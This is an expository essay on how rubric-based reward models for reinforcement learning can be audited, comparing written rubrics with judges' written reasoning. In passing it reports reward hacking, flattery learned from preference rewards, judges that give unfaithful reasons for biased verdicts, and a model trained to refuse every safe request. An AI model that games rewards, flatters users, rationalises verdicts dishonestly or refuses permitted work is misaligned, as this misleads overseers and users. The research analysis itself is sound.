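# Rubric or Reasoning: What Makes Rubric-Based Reward Models Auditable

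## How a response becomes a reward, and what can be read along the way

A rubric-based reward model is a language model that grades text against a written list of criteria, and developers use the grades to train another language model. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, counts the method among the most popular topics in current AI research. Developers use it for tasks where no program can check the answer, such as medical advice or creative writing. Its supporters claim that these rewards are auditable, meaning that a person can see why a response got its reward, tell whether the reward was right, and correct the cause if it was not. They disagree about which part of the reward makes it auditable.

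After a language model has learned to predict text, developers shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a query. A scoring procedure gives each response a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. The algorithm receives only the reward, so if the reward happens to favour long answers, the policy will learn to write long answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted the reward to measure.

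In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from a deterministic check, such as a known answer or a set of unit tests. For open-ended questions, the older solution is a scalar reward model, which outputs a score and no text. Developers train it to reproduce people's choices between pairs of responses. *CAMEL* (2026) gives the usual form, in which the probability that people prefer response a to response b is σ(s_a − s_b), where s is the model's score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Only differences between scores affect this probability, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that a score's absolute value has no probabilistic meaning.

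Suppose such a model scores one answer 1.8 and another 1.1. The difference of 0.7 predicts that people would prefer the first answer about 67% of the time. The scores show nothing more, so the gap might come from a missing fact or a friendlier tone. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) write that preference-based reward models overfit to features such as response length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases. The cause is no easier to correct than to find, because the standard exists only in aggregate across many comparisons. Wolfe notes that when the standard changes, developers have to adjust the comparisons or collect them again.

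### From query to number

In a rubric-based reward, several readable texts come between the response and the score. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Han, Yan and colleagues (2026) define a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria, each of which an evaluator can check independently. Some developers apply one fixed rubric to every query. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues instead gave a language model each query and a reference answer, and had it write 7 to 20 criteria and label each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

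The judge, the language model that does the grading, then reads the query, one response and the rubric, and returns a verdict on each criterion. Many judges also write out their reasoning about the response. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes ReVeR, a system that keeps all of this on record. Its judge may run a short program to count words or check a format, and the judge's final message contains an explanation and a score for every criterion.

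The last component is the aggregator, the rule that turns the verdicts into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues set down the standard form, which they call explicit aggregation:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, w is the weight of a criterion, and c is 1 if the judge finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight makes rewards comparable across queries whose rubrics differ in length.

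This invented example shows the arithmetic. Its criteria illustrate grading and are not clinical guidance. A user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure medicine. The policy answers that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some of these medicines, suggests paracetamol instead, and advises the user to read the leaflet in the box.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's reasoning | Verdict | Points |
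|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure or weaken the medicine | 5 | The response opens with this warning. | yes | 5 |
| Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | The response mentions only the leaflet, which is neither. | no | 0 |
| Suggests another painkiller | 2 | The response suggests paracetamol. | yes | 2 |

The response earns 7 of 10 points, so its reward is 0.7. The effect of that reward depends on the rewards of other responses to the same query. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each query and trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares those responses with each other. Training makes this response more likely if the group's average reward is 0.5 and less likely if the average is 0.9.

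### Three things to dispute in a reward of 0.7

A person who thinks that 0.7 is wrong may have any of three objections, and each concerns a different text.

A reader may object to the standard. Perhaps a leaflet should count as a source of advice, or the rubric should require the response to ask which medicine the user takes. The criteria and their weights define the standard, so a person can read it before the policy writes any responses and can fix a problem by rewriting a criterion.

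The judge may also misapply a sound standard. Suppose the answer had ended with "or ask your pharmacist" and the judge had overlooked it. The auditor could not find the error from the rubric alone and would have to compare the judge's verdict on that criterion, and the reasoning beside it, with the response.

The remaining objection is to how the aggregator combined the verdicts. With the same verdicts, the ibuprofen answer earns 0 if every criterion must pass and 1 if one failure is allowed. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had a judge grade security reports against a model-written checklist. With the judge's answers held fixed, changing the rule from "every check must pass" to "at most one may fail" raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

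A weighted sum also discards information that an auditor needs. In the example, a response that gives only the warning and one that omits it but does both of the other things each earn 0.5, though they are very different answers to a patient. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) makes the general point that different patterns of verdicts can receive the same reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide to this kind of training, advises developers to log every response with the reward for each component, because the total hides how the policy earned it.

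### What has followed the weighted sum

The weighted sum remains the default, but it has several variants, including one that gives negative weights to criteria describing bad behaviour. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 paper on clinical advice, uses a version that divides the total by the sum of the positive weights alone, then clips the result to between 0 and 1.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also objects that a sum lets criteria compensate for one another, so a policy can offset a missing warning with easy extras. It instead sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only when the response meets every criterion in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a gate that sets the whole reward to zero if a response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. ReVeR ranks responses first by the number of mandatory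 rules they satisfy and uses graded quality scores only to break ties.

A person could apply any of these rules by hand, but others are more complex. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of the dependencies between criteria and adjusts each score accordingly, and *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* uses a neural network to estimate how difficult each criterion is and how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones. This may well produce a better reward, but it also moves part of the combining rule back into a model's parameters, where nobody can read it.

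The same thing happens, more completely, in what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, where the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one overall rating from 1 to 10. They prompt the judge for only that integer, so a reader can still see the rubric but not the individual verdicts, the reasoning or the rule that combined them. This variant gave the strongest results overall in their experiments, with a relative gain of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations graded against physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that explicit weights, which did less well overall, are easier to interpret.

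Even with explicit aggregation, a criterion's actual influence may differ from its stated weight. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward gain of a criterion as the average score the judge gives to responses that satisfy it, minus the average for responses that do not. The criterion's actual influence is its weight multiplied by this gain. If a judge recognises the ibuprofen warning so unreliably that the gain is 0.4, the weight of 5 works like a weight of 2, and the warning counts no more than a paracetamol criterion the judge always gets right.

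For yes/no verdicts from Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, Fan and colleagues found a mean gain of 0.71, with considerable variation between criteria. When they evened out the gains with the judge's raw scores and the true labels, the share of response groups in the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. So unequal gains are not simply a defect to remove, but they do mean that an auditor who knows only the rubric does not know how much each criterion counts.

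### When a readable text is not the cause

The judge's stated reasoning in the ibuprofen example may not be the actual reason the second verdict was "no". The judge might have returned "no" because the answer was short, and added the remark about the leaflet because it fits the criterion.

Reasoning is faithful when it states the considerations that produced the verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and an explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a court that receives a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match how the system reached the prediction. This may be worse than no explanation, since the court will rely on it.

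A judge's critique can influence its verdict only if the critique comes first. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanations that a decision causally depends on from explanations that reflect how the model decided. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared judges that write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Yet putting the verdict first produced the best policies on average in 12 of 16 settings.

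Writing the reasoning before the score does not guarantee that a reader can tell which steps determined it, either. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) studied models that reason in writing about mathematics problems. They restarted a model 50 times from each step of its reasoning and counted how often it reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences questioning whether it had made a mistake. The first left the chance of reaching the final answer unchanged, while the second raised it from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to identify the important steps from the text beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance the measurements would allow. The study covered models solving problems, not judges applying a rubric, but both write the same kind of text.

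Investigators usually run a counterfactual test, in which they change one of three texts in the grading pipeline, hold the other inputs fixed, and check whether the verdict changes as it should.

- **The criterion.** Reverse "suggests another painkiller" to "does not suggest another painkiller", and the "yes" should become "no" (a kind of test that the judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) mostly failed).
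- **The response.** Add "ask your pharmacist", and the verdict on the second criterion should become "yes" while the other two stay as they are.
- **The reasoning.** Replace the remark about the leaflet with a statement that the response does mention a pharmacist. If the verdict depends on the reasoning, it should follow.

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, ran a test of this sort on legal decisions by seven open-weight models. They kept the facts of a case and swapped the statute or precedent behind the verdict for an unrelated one. When required to name the governing authority, the models named the right one in at least two thirds of their answers. On one benchmark, CaseHOLD, swapping the authority changed the verdict at most 21.7% of the time, so even a correctly cited authority usually made no difference to the verdict.

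Passing such a test is good evidence of faithfulness, but not proof. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions.

### Rubric, reasoning, or both

One view is that the rubric makes these rewards auditable. *Open Rubric System* (2026) contrasts an opaque scalar with principles that a person can inspect and edit. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) calls a reward decomposed and auditable when it grades named criteria one by one, but also shows how a rubric can reward a dishonest answer. On this view, the person who disputes the 0.7 should start from the three criteria and their weights, since a person can change those.

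Another answer is the judge's reasoning. The argument is that only the remark about the leaflet connects the general standard to this response. Generative reward models write an explanation before they give a score or preference, and can do so without a rubric. *CAMEL* credits them with a transparency that scalar models lack. *RubricBench* (2026) objects that without explicit criteria these models often invent critiques to justify biased judgments.

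The third answer is that an auditor needs both the rubric and the reasoning. This view is especially natural when a model writes new criteria for every query, because the rubric is then itself a product of model reasoning. In the ibuprofen case, defenders of this view would point out that either a clearer criterion or a better judge might resolve the dispute over the leaflet, and that someone who sees only the criterion or only the remark cannot tell which is needed.

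## The view that the written rubric makes rewards auditable

Defenders of the rubric first argue that developers write the criteria before the policy produces anything, so a person can judge them without waiting to see which responses they favour. For example, a pharmacist could have settled the dispute over the leaflet before training began.

A judge with a fixed rubric also scores every response against the same text. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a rubric frozen word for word as a fixed, reproducible instrument, because the same record of an agent's actions then always receives the same verdict. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) built a system called RULERS around this idea in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*. A language model turns a human-written rubric into a checklist with scoring levels and rules about evidence.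 The system then locks the result with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, and gives the judge the same version for every response. The consistency comes entirely from this lock, since the model might write a different checklist on another day.

Named criteria let people dispute a rubric one line at a time, since a developer can apply each criterion alone and find the one responsible for a verdict. Developers can also keep old versions of a rubric, compare them, and record who changed a line and why. *Open Rubric System* adds that the judge should state its criteria and weights before scoring, and that something outside the judge should combine the verdicts. It calls the result a "fully auditable structured trace", although its judge writes new criteria for each comparison.

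### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

Much of this case already appears in OpenAI's work on safety training. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) wanted a chatbot that would refuse dangerous requests briefly and politely but answer harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. Human comparisons had caused problems. Some annotators preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help users in other countries. In another case, too few of the comparisons for safe requests had a refusal as the worse answer, and the trained model refused every safe request in the evaluation set. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, and the team found the fault only after training the policy.

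Mu and colleagues replaced those comparisons with propositions, which are yes/no statements about a response. Their list of 21 includes "contains a short apology", "uses judgmental language" and "contains disallowed content". Rules then specify which propositions are desirable for each type of request. A request for help with a violent crime calls for a short apology and a clear refusal without judgmental language. Someone asking about methods of self-harm should get a gentler refusal that acknowledges their emotional state, and a harmless request should get an answer.

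The judge wrote no explanation. It answered each proposition with "yes" or "no", and the system used the probability of "yes" as a number. By multiplying the relevant probabilities, the system also estimated how likely the response was to belong to each of five classes, which range from "ideal" to "disallowed". These numbers are the features φ in the reward:

R_total = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

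There were 20 features for firm refusals, 23 for gentle refusals and 18 for compliance. R_rm is the score from an ordinary scalar reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons.

The team learned the weights w from data. For each prompt, a model wrote four responses, and the rules determined their correct order. For every pair where response a should rank above response b, the loss was max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)), which is zero when a scores at least 1 higher than b. With so few weights, the fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The team also tried setting the weights by hand, from 1 for an ideal response down to −1 for disallowed content, but this generally made the policy refuse more safe requests.

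Human evaluators judged that the policy trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content 97.3% of the time and needless refusals 97.0% of the time. The policy trained on human safety comparisons scored 100% and 84.7%. The F1 scores combining the two measures were 97.1 for rule-based rewards, 91.7 for the human data, and 95.8 for a third policy trained without any safety data. Rule-based rewards therefore improved only slightly on training without safety data, and their main benefit was avoiding the needless refusals that came with the human data.

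OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* reports that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, and that developers can update the reward by changing or adding rules, without extensive retraining. VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* quotes a further argument for the method, that annotators cannot follow an instruction to pick the safer answer, so developers have to narrow it until they are left with "the same rules we give to a model". On this argument, the older method also relied on a rubric, but it was hidden in the annotators' choices.

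These rewards were only partly readable, however. The total still included R_rm, so someone who had read all 21 propositions could still be unable to explain why one response scored higher than another. Mu and colleagues limit their claim to behaviour that can be broken into explicit, easily judged propositions, and expect more difficulty with tasks such as writing a good essay. OpenAI warns that moving safety checks from people to models can reduce human oversight, which is in tension with a claim of auditability.

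### ARGO: writing down what a reward model has learned

Rule-based rewards start from a standard that people wrote. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) instead uses rubrics to find out what existing scalar reward models have learned. Its method is called ARGO, for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization.

Given a prompt x and two responses, the reward model produces a probability that the first response is better. A language model with fixed parameters acts as the judge. It reads a candidate rubric, reasons about the responses and produces a probability of its own. ARGO looks for the rubric that brings the two probabilities closest together on average:

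minimise over rubrics: average of KL( rm(y₁ > y₂ | x), llm(y₁ > y₂ | x, rubric) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Suppose the reward model gives the first response an 80% chance of being better. By the standard formula, the divergence is about 0.007 if a rubric leads the judge to 75%, and about 0.19 if it leaves the judge at 50%. The search therefore favours rubrics that reproduce the strength of the reward model's preferences as well as their direction.

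A second language model writes the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write better ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The writer produces candidate rubrics, each typically with criteria, descriptions and a scoring scheme.
2. The judge applies each rubric to a set of response pairs, and the rubric's score is its agreement with the reward model.
3. A reinforcement learning update makes the writer more likely to produce high-scoring rubrics.
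4. ARGO reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the writer's prompt to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied this to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups of people.

| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Who they were | People similar to ordinary ChatGPT users | Experts with more knowledge of OpenAI's policies |
| First criteria in the rubric | Relevance, then concrete deliverables such as code and lists | The exact answer requested with few extras, then factual and technical accuracy |
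| Biases in favour | Accepting the user's premise; a confident, affirming tone | Direct answers; refusals under 60 words |
| Biases against | Caution, or declining to guess | Menus of options, invented details, false claims to have used a tool |

Accuracy came fourth in the rubric for Population A. The entry for concrete deliverables describes them as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". Sodhi and colleagues warn that training on this reward could produce a model that confidently supplies whatever the user asked for while making more and more factual errors, and they compare this risk to GPT-4o's flattery of users. They also studied a reward model for web pages. Its rubric gave layout and typography more weight than working features, and the reward model did prefer a better-looking page with broken buttons.

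This is the best evidence for the rubric view so far. Anyone can find a mild preference for flattery in a short list and decide whether they want it, whereas few people would find it by reading thousands of comparisons. However, the two populations also saw different prompts and responses, so the differences between their rubrics can't be attributed to taste alone.

The learned rubrics also describe the reward model incompletely. For Population A, rubrics trained on the reward model's labels reached about 76% accuracy on held-out pairs, against about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' original choices. Sodhi and colleagues suggest that the reward model smooths out noise in people's choices, which gives the search a cleaner target. But their stated measure of accuracy is agreement with the reward model, and if they used it for both sets, it favored the rubrics trained on that model's labels.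 Even at 76%, the judge and the reward model disagree on about one pair in four. A bias that shows up mainly in those pairs could be missing from the rubric.

### What the more accurate rubrics gave up

ARGO's rubrics for Population B changed during training in a way that complicates the case for them. In the first 200 steps they contained many gates, which are rules that cap a score. For example, an invented citation limited the overall score to 3. From step 200 to 599 they relied on percentage weights, such as 30% for fulfilling the task and 20% for accuracy, with instructions for adjusting the weights by topic. After step 600 most of the gates and weights disappeared, and the rubrics largely left the judge to combine the criteria. Accuracy rose sharply between these stages.

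So the rubrics that best matched the reward model contained the least information about how much each criterion counts. Someone auditing a late rubric knows that accuracy and natural phrasing both matter, but has to guess which takes priority when they conflict. Auditors most want to know about these conflicts, and Sodhi and colleagues write that subtle preferences settle such trade-offs even when the broad criteria look alike.

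Sodhi and colleagues call the early gates brittle and easy to misapply, but a defender of explicit weights could reasonably reply that the fault may lie with whoever applies them. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) argues that writing a combining rule into a prompt does not make it reliable, because the language model still has to execute the rule internally. Its system turns the rule into a graph of operations that ordinary software runs in order, which leaves a visible path to the decision. If ARGO's judges were bad at applying caps and percentages, software might have recovered the lost accuracy and kept the weights, but ARGO did not include that comparison.

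RULERS has a similar tension. Its judge must support its scores with evidence from the text, which the system checks mechanically where it can. But the final score comes from a regression with second-order polynomial terms, fitted to 200 texts that people had scored. With GPT-4o as the judge on a set of student essays, agreement with human scores was 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.44 when the same model scored the essays directly from the rubric. Hong and colleagues found that the regression alone did not explain such gains. Even so, a reader cannot work out the final score from the locked rubric.

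Sodhi and colleagues say it also remains unclear how reliably developers can edit a criterion to remove an unwanted preference and get a better policy as a result. They call for experiments that change a learned rubric, train on the changed version and measure the effect on the policy.

*RubricOpt* (Chen, Wu et al., 2026) comes close to that experiment. Its policies were trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, with a rubric in the prompt during training but not during testing. One copy of the policy then continued training with the old rubric while another continued with a revised one. The revision had mixed effects, even though it drew on feedback that came partly from the final test items, which should have helped it. The rubric was context for training and never produced a reward, so the result bears only indirectly on ARGO's question.

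The evidence is better for rule-based rewards. When Mu and colleagues added their rules to a reward model trained on outdated safety data, the policy became safer and its needless refusals fell by 10%. Changing the written standard changed the policy as they intended. But the behaviour was narrow and easy to recognise, and they added a whole set of rules, whereas ARGO's question is about removing one learned taste.

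### How much there is to read

Defenders of the fixed rubric can also point to how much reading an audit requires. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on about 117,000 prompts with eight responses to each. I calculated the following totals from their figures.

| What the auditor reads | Texts in one pass over the prompts |
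|---|---|
| One fixed rubric | 1 |
| A generated rubric for each prompt | 117,000 |
| The judge's reasoning about each response | 117,000 × 8 = 936,000 |

In that study, a judge set to high reasoning effort wrote about 982 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time, so the reasoning comes to roughly 919 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a person would need about 46,000 hours to read it, or 23 years of full-time work. Generated rubrics are shorter, but there are still far too many to read. With the 7 to 20 criteria that Gunjal and colleagues asked for, 117,000 rubrics contain between 819,000 and 2.34 million criteria. A second pass over the prompts would double the reasoning, because the policy would write new responses, but the fixed rubric would still be one document.

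Nobody would audit by reading everything. A few hundred randomly chosen pieces of reasoning would reveal any common mistake, though probably not a rare one. The single document also does not show how the judge applied it to any of the 936,000 responses. But the comparison does show that people can read all of a fixed standard, including the parts that matter in only one of ten thousand responses.

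### Whether the readable criterion decides the case

The main objection is that a judge can receive a criterion and decide on some other basis. *Do reward models encode what their labels claim*, a LessWrong post, raises this worry about ArmoRM, a reward model that divides its score into 19 labelled components such as helpfulness, safety and honesty. If the "safety" component does not measure safety, the labels are, in the post's words, "a UI layer on a black box". A judge given a rubric may likewise see "suggests another painkiller" and in practice reward any response that sounds helpful. The criterion the auditor reads would then have little to do with the reward.

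Judges do have trouble applying criteria consistently. Hong and colleagues describe "rubric execution drift", in which the effective meaning of a criterion shifts with the phrasing of the prompt, the order of the criteria or the choice of judge. Han and colleagues report that safety judges remain sensitive to how developers phrase a rubric. In Mu and colleagues' work on rule-based rewards, models of four sizes judged the same propositions against the same written standard, and average accuracy ranged from 43.8% for the smallest to 93.6% for the largest.

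Defenders reply that developers can test for this, and that those accuracy figures came from such a test. The researchers labelled each proposition by hand for 518 responses and compared the judge's answers with their own. The largest judge was right 99.6% of the time about threatening language but only 82.9% of the time about whether a response fully complied with the request, so developers could see which lines to trust. These figures may be somewhat high, since the team had tuned the judge's prompts on the same responses.

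Other tests need no human labels. *PReMISE* (2026) lists several ways to audit a rubric, including checking whether judges still agree after someone edits it and whether verdicts stay the same under small changes to the wording. One can also reverse a criterion, as in the counterfactual test described earlier. There is some evidence that judges respond to the text. Asgari and colleagues found that changing a rubric's content raised the share of correct reports that passed from 2% to 100%, while changing the judge moved it by only a few points.

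The reply works best for fixed rubrics. A developer with 21 propositions can label examples for each, measure the judge's accuracy once, and rely on that measurement for every response the rubric grades, at least while the responses resemble the test examples. If a model writes a new rubric for each of 117,000 prompts, nobody can test each criterion, so the developer has to test the rubric writer and the judge on a sample and trust them with the rest.

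## The view that the judge's reasoning makes rewards auditable

Testing a judge on all 21 of OpenAI's propositions shows a developer how often it gets each one wrong, but not why it marked down a particular answer. People who think the judge's reasoning makes rewards auditable focus on explaining individual judgments, and they rely on generative reward models, which write out their reasoning for each one.

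### From bare scores to written critiques

A scalar reward model scores a response in a single pass, so any reasoning about quality stays implicit. In *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024) had the model write a critique before predicting a score from it. This raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, by 4.65 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 5.84 points for a 70-billion-parameter model.

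*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, did something similar for models that check mathematical solutions. Its verifier writes a step-by-step check and then answers whether the solution is correct, and the score is the probability of "Yes". In one problem, Tim replaces cable with Netflix, Hulu and Disney Plus. Hulu and Disney Plus cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The solution counted $8 for the pair. A scalar verifier gave it 0.999 out of 1. The generative verifier wrote that the pair costs $20 before the discount and $16 after it, and scored the solution 0.0015. A reader can check this arithmetic and see that the solution treated $10 as the price of the pair instead of the price of each service.

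*MM-RLHF* (2025) applied the idea to models that handle images as well as text. One component learns to write critiques from the reasons human annotators gave, and another scores the response using the query and the critique.

However, good critiques are expensive to collect, while labels showing which of two responses is better are plentiful. In 2025 developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning, which can work with the labels alone. *Think-RM* (2025) and *ReasonGRM* (2025) both combine it with supervised training on written reasoning, as does the model I describe next.

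### One round of training

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that reads a query and two responses, reasons in writing, and names the better response. They began with about 8,700 worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the first drafts, and about a quarter of them were wrong. For those, the team gave OpenAI's o3 the prompt, the failed reasoning and the correct answer, and had it write new reasoning that led to that answer.

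The judge then went through reinforcement learning on about 64,000 labelled pairs. For each pair, the loop works like this:

1. The judge writes seven separate judgments. If the query is conversational, its instructions tell it to write criteria with weights, justify them, compare the responses while quoting or summarising them, and end with A or B. If the query is about mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself before comparing.
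2. A program extracts the final letter and compares it with the label. The judgment earns +1 if they match and −1 if they do not.
3. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation. With five right judgments and two wrong ones, the average is about 0.43, so each right judgment gets about +0.63 and each wrong one about −1.58.
4. The update makes every token of a right judgment more likely and every token of a wrong one less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

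The criteria, weights, quotations and final letter of a judgment therefore all receive the same +0.63.

The best version averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, compared with 78.8% for the best scalar model in the comparison, which had more than twice as many parameters. Chen and colleagues also call the reasoning highly interpretable and say it makes the judging process transparent. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) still uses this kind of reward, giving a judgment +1 for matching the human label and −1 otherwise, with an extra point if the judge is right with the responses in both orders.

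### The argument from application

The case for auditing through this text has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A criterion does not settle its own application.
2. The decision about a particular response is made when the judge applies the criterion to it.
3. Only the judge's reasoning records that step.
4. Therefore only the reasoning shows why this response got this reward.

*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that supports the opening premise. It comes from Surge AI, where experts write rubrics for training and testing models. A user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric that takes "improve my Spanish" literally rewards beginner vocabulary lists, which the rest of the message shows are useless to this user. The example is about people writing criteria,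 but a judge applying "helps the user improve their Spanish" also has to choose between the literal reading and the one that fits the whole message.

The ibuprofen answer from earlier also allows two defensible readings of one criterion, "Tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist". On a strict reading, the answer fails because it mentions only the leaflet, and the user needs someone who can ask which blood-pressure medicine they take. On a looser reading, it passes because the criterion is meant to send the user to a reliable source before they combine the two drugs, and the leaflet is one. The strict reading gives a reward of 0.7 and the looser one gives 1.0. If the group's average is 0.8, training makes the answer less likely under the strict reading and more likely under the looser one, although the rubric is identical. The judge's remark that the response "mentions only the leaflet,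 which is neither" shows an auditor that the judge appears to have used the strict reading.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), who build these models, also write in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that producing a critique forces the judge to identify the dimensions that matter in the case at hand, such as a program's logic rather than its comments. They expect this to protect the judge from the surface biases of scalar models.

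RM-R1 seems to show the benefit. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, it gave accuracy a weight of 40%, with the stated reason that correct medical information is crucial, and preferred the list it rated as more accurate. A version trained without the worked examples described the other list as relevant, comprehensive and well organised. That version also listed its criteria, so requiring a judge to name criteria does not ensure that it names the right ones.

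### How much a criterion leaves open

How much a judge has to decide depends on who wrote the criterion. A criterion like "Uses fewer than 200 words" leaves the judge almost nothing to decide. Mehta and colleagues address the Spanish problem in the rubric itself by having its writers read several responses and restate the user's intent before writing any criteria.

They then test each criterion by grading a reference response by hand and checking that the judge agrees. Next, they edit the response so that the correct verdict flips and check that the judge's verdict flips too. One criterion, which required a poem to "avoid alliteration", failed this test because the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration. The writers specified that alliteration meant the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, and the judge then agreed with them on both versions. A defender of the rubric could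 fix the leaflet criterion in the same way.

But the new wording needs interpreting too. Whether "his" carries a stress depends on how someone reads the line. A rule that leaflets don't count doesn't settle how to treat an answer that sends the user to a nurse or a telephone helpline. The test also covers only responses that exist when someone writes the criterion, and the policy will later produce others. So only a weaker version of the premise holds, which is that careful writers can narrow the choice but rarely remove it. Even narrowing it takes a lot of work, since the training set has 1,000 prompts with 10 to 40 criteria each.

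Mehta and colleagues cite a finding by Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) that clear criteria matter more to a judge's reliability than asking it to reason step by step, which adds little once the criteria are clear. But the argument here is about whether a person can see how the judge reached its verdicts, not whether the verdicts are reliable.

### Whether only the reasoning records the decision

The premise that the judge makes its decision while applying the criterion is mostly right. But the 0.7 also depends on the weights of 5, 3 and 2, which a person set in advance. And the judge may habitually read "doctor or pharmacist" strictly, in which case its training largely determined its decision before it saw the answer.

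An auditor could discover such a habit without reading any reasoning, by changing the source of advice that the response mentions, as in the counterfactual test described earlier. So the reasoning is not the only evidence of how the judge applies a criterion. But it is useful in practice, because without the remark about the leaflet, the auditor would have to suspect the leaflet before running this test.

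There may also be more than one record. Zhang and colleagues sample K different rationales for the same solution, normally 32, and average the results:

score = (1/K) × [p₁(Yes) + p₂(Yes) + … + p_K(Yes)]

Here pᵢ(Yes) is the probability of "Yes" after rationale i. In one algebra problem, a rationale correctly showed that the solution had the wrong intercept for a line, −11.5 instead of −13, and concluded "No". But the averaged score was 0.438, so the verifier must have given "Yes" a much higher probability after some of its other rationales. An auditor who read only the correct rationale would badly misjudge how the solution got its score.

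### Right answers for any reason

The weakest step is from "records" to "shows why". The text shows why a response got its reward only if it is faithful, and nothing in the training loop checks that. Wang and colleagues make the gap explicit by splitting the judge's output into two factors:

P(critique, verdict | query, responses) = P(critique | query, responses) × P(verdict | query, responses, critique)

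They argue that training on the final preference supervises only the second factor. The update does change the wording of the critique, but only based on whether the verdict that followed was correct.

Bad reasoning seldom reaches the right answer to a math problem because there are so many possible answers, but it can easily pick the better of two responses, since guessing is right half the time. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem in 2024, when they kept only the model-written rationales that ended in the correct "Yes" or "No". Many were still poor, so they gave the model that wrote them a reference solution to work from.

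Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge wrote that both were factually correct and preferred the first for its structure. A human critic also preferred the first, but because the second contained historical errors. The judge's verdict earns full reward even though its critique missed those errors. In the models they tested, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 20–30% of correct verdicts.

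Training can reinforce misleading explanations when a judge relies on a cue that is right more often than not. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. A judge that always chooses the longer response then earns an average reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, while a judge that guesses earns 0. If the first judge habitually explains its choices by talking about accuracy, training will reinforce that explanation along with the choice. Pure guessing would do little lasting harm, because training would penalize the judge's critiques about as often as it rewarded them.

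The worked examples raise a similar doubt. When o3 rewrote Claude's failed reasoning, it already had the verdict it needed to reach. *GRAM-R²* (2025) deliberately trains a reward model on such reasoning, using a "preference-proving" model to write justifications for existing labels. This need not make the resulting judge unfaithful, since students learn to solve problems from worked solutions whose author knew the answer. But the judge does learn partly from text written to defend a predetermined conclusion.

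The same doubt applies to the weights that RM-R1 writes. In the sickle-cell case it gave accuracy a weight of 40%, but no program multiplied anything by 0.4, and the reward depended on the letter at the end. Asking for weights makes the judge write out its priorities, but its verdict may not follow them.

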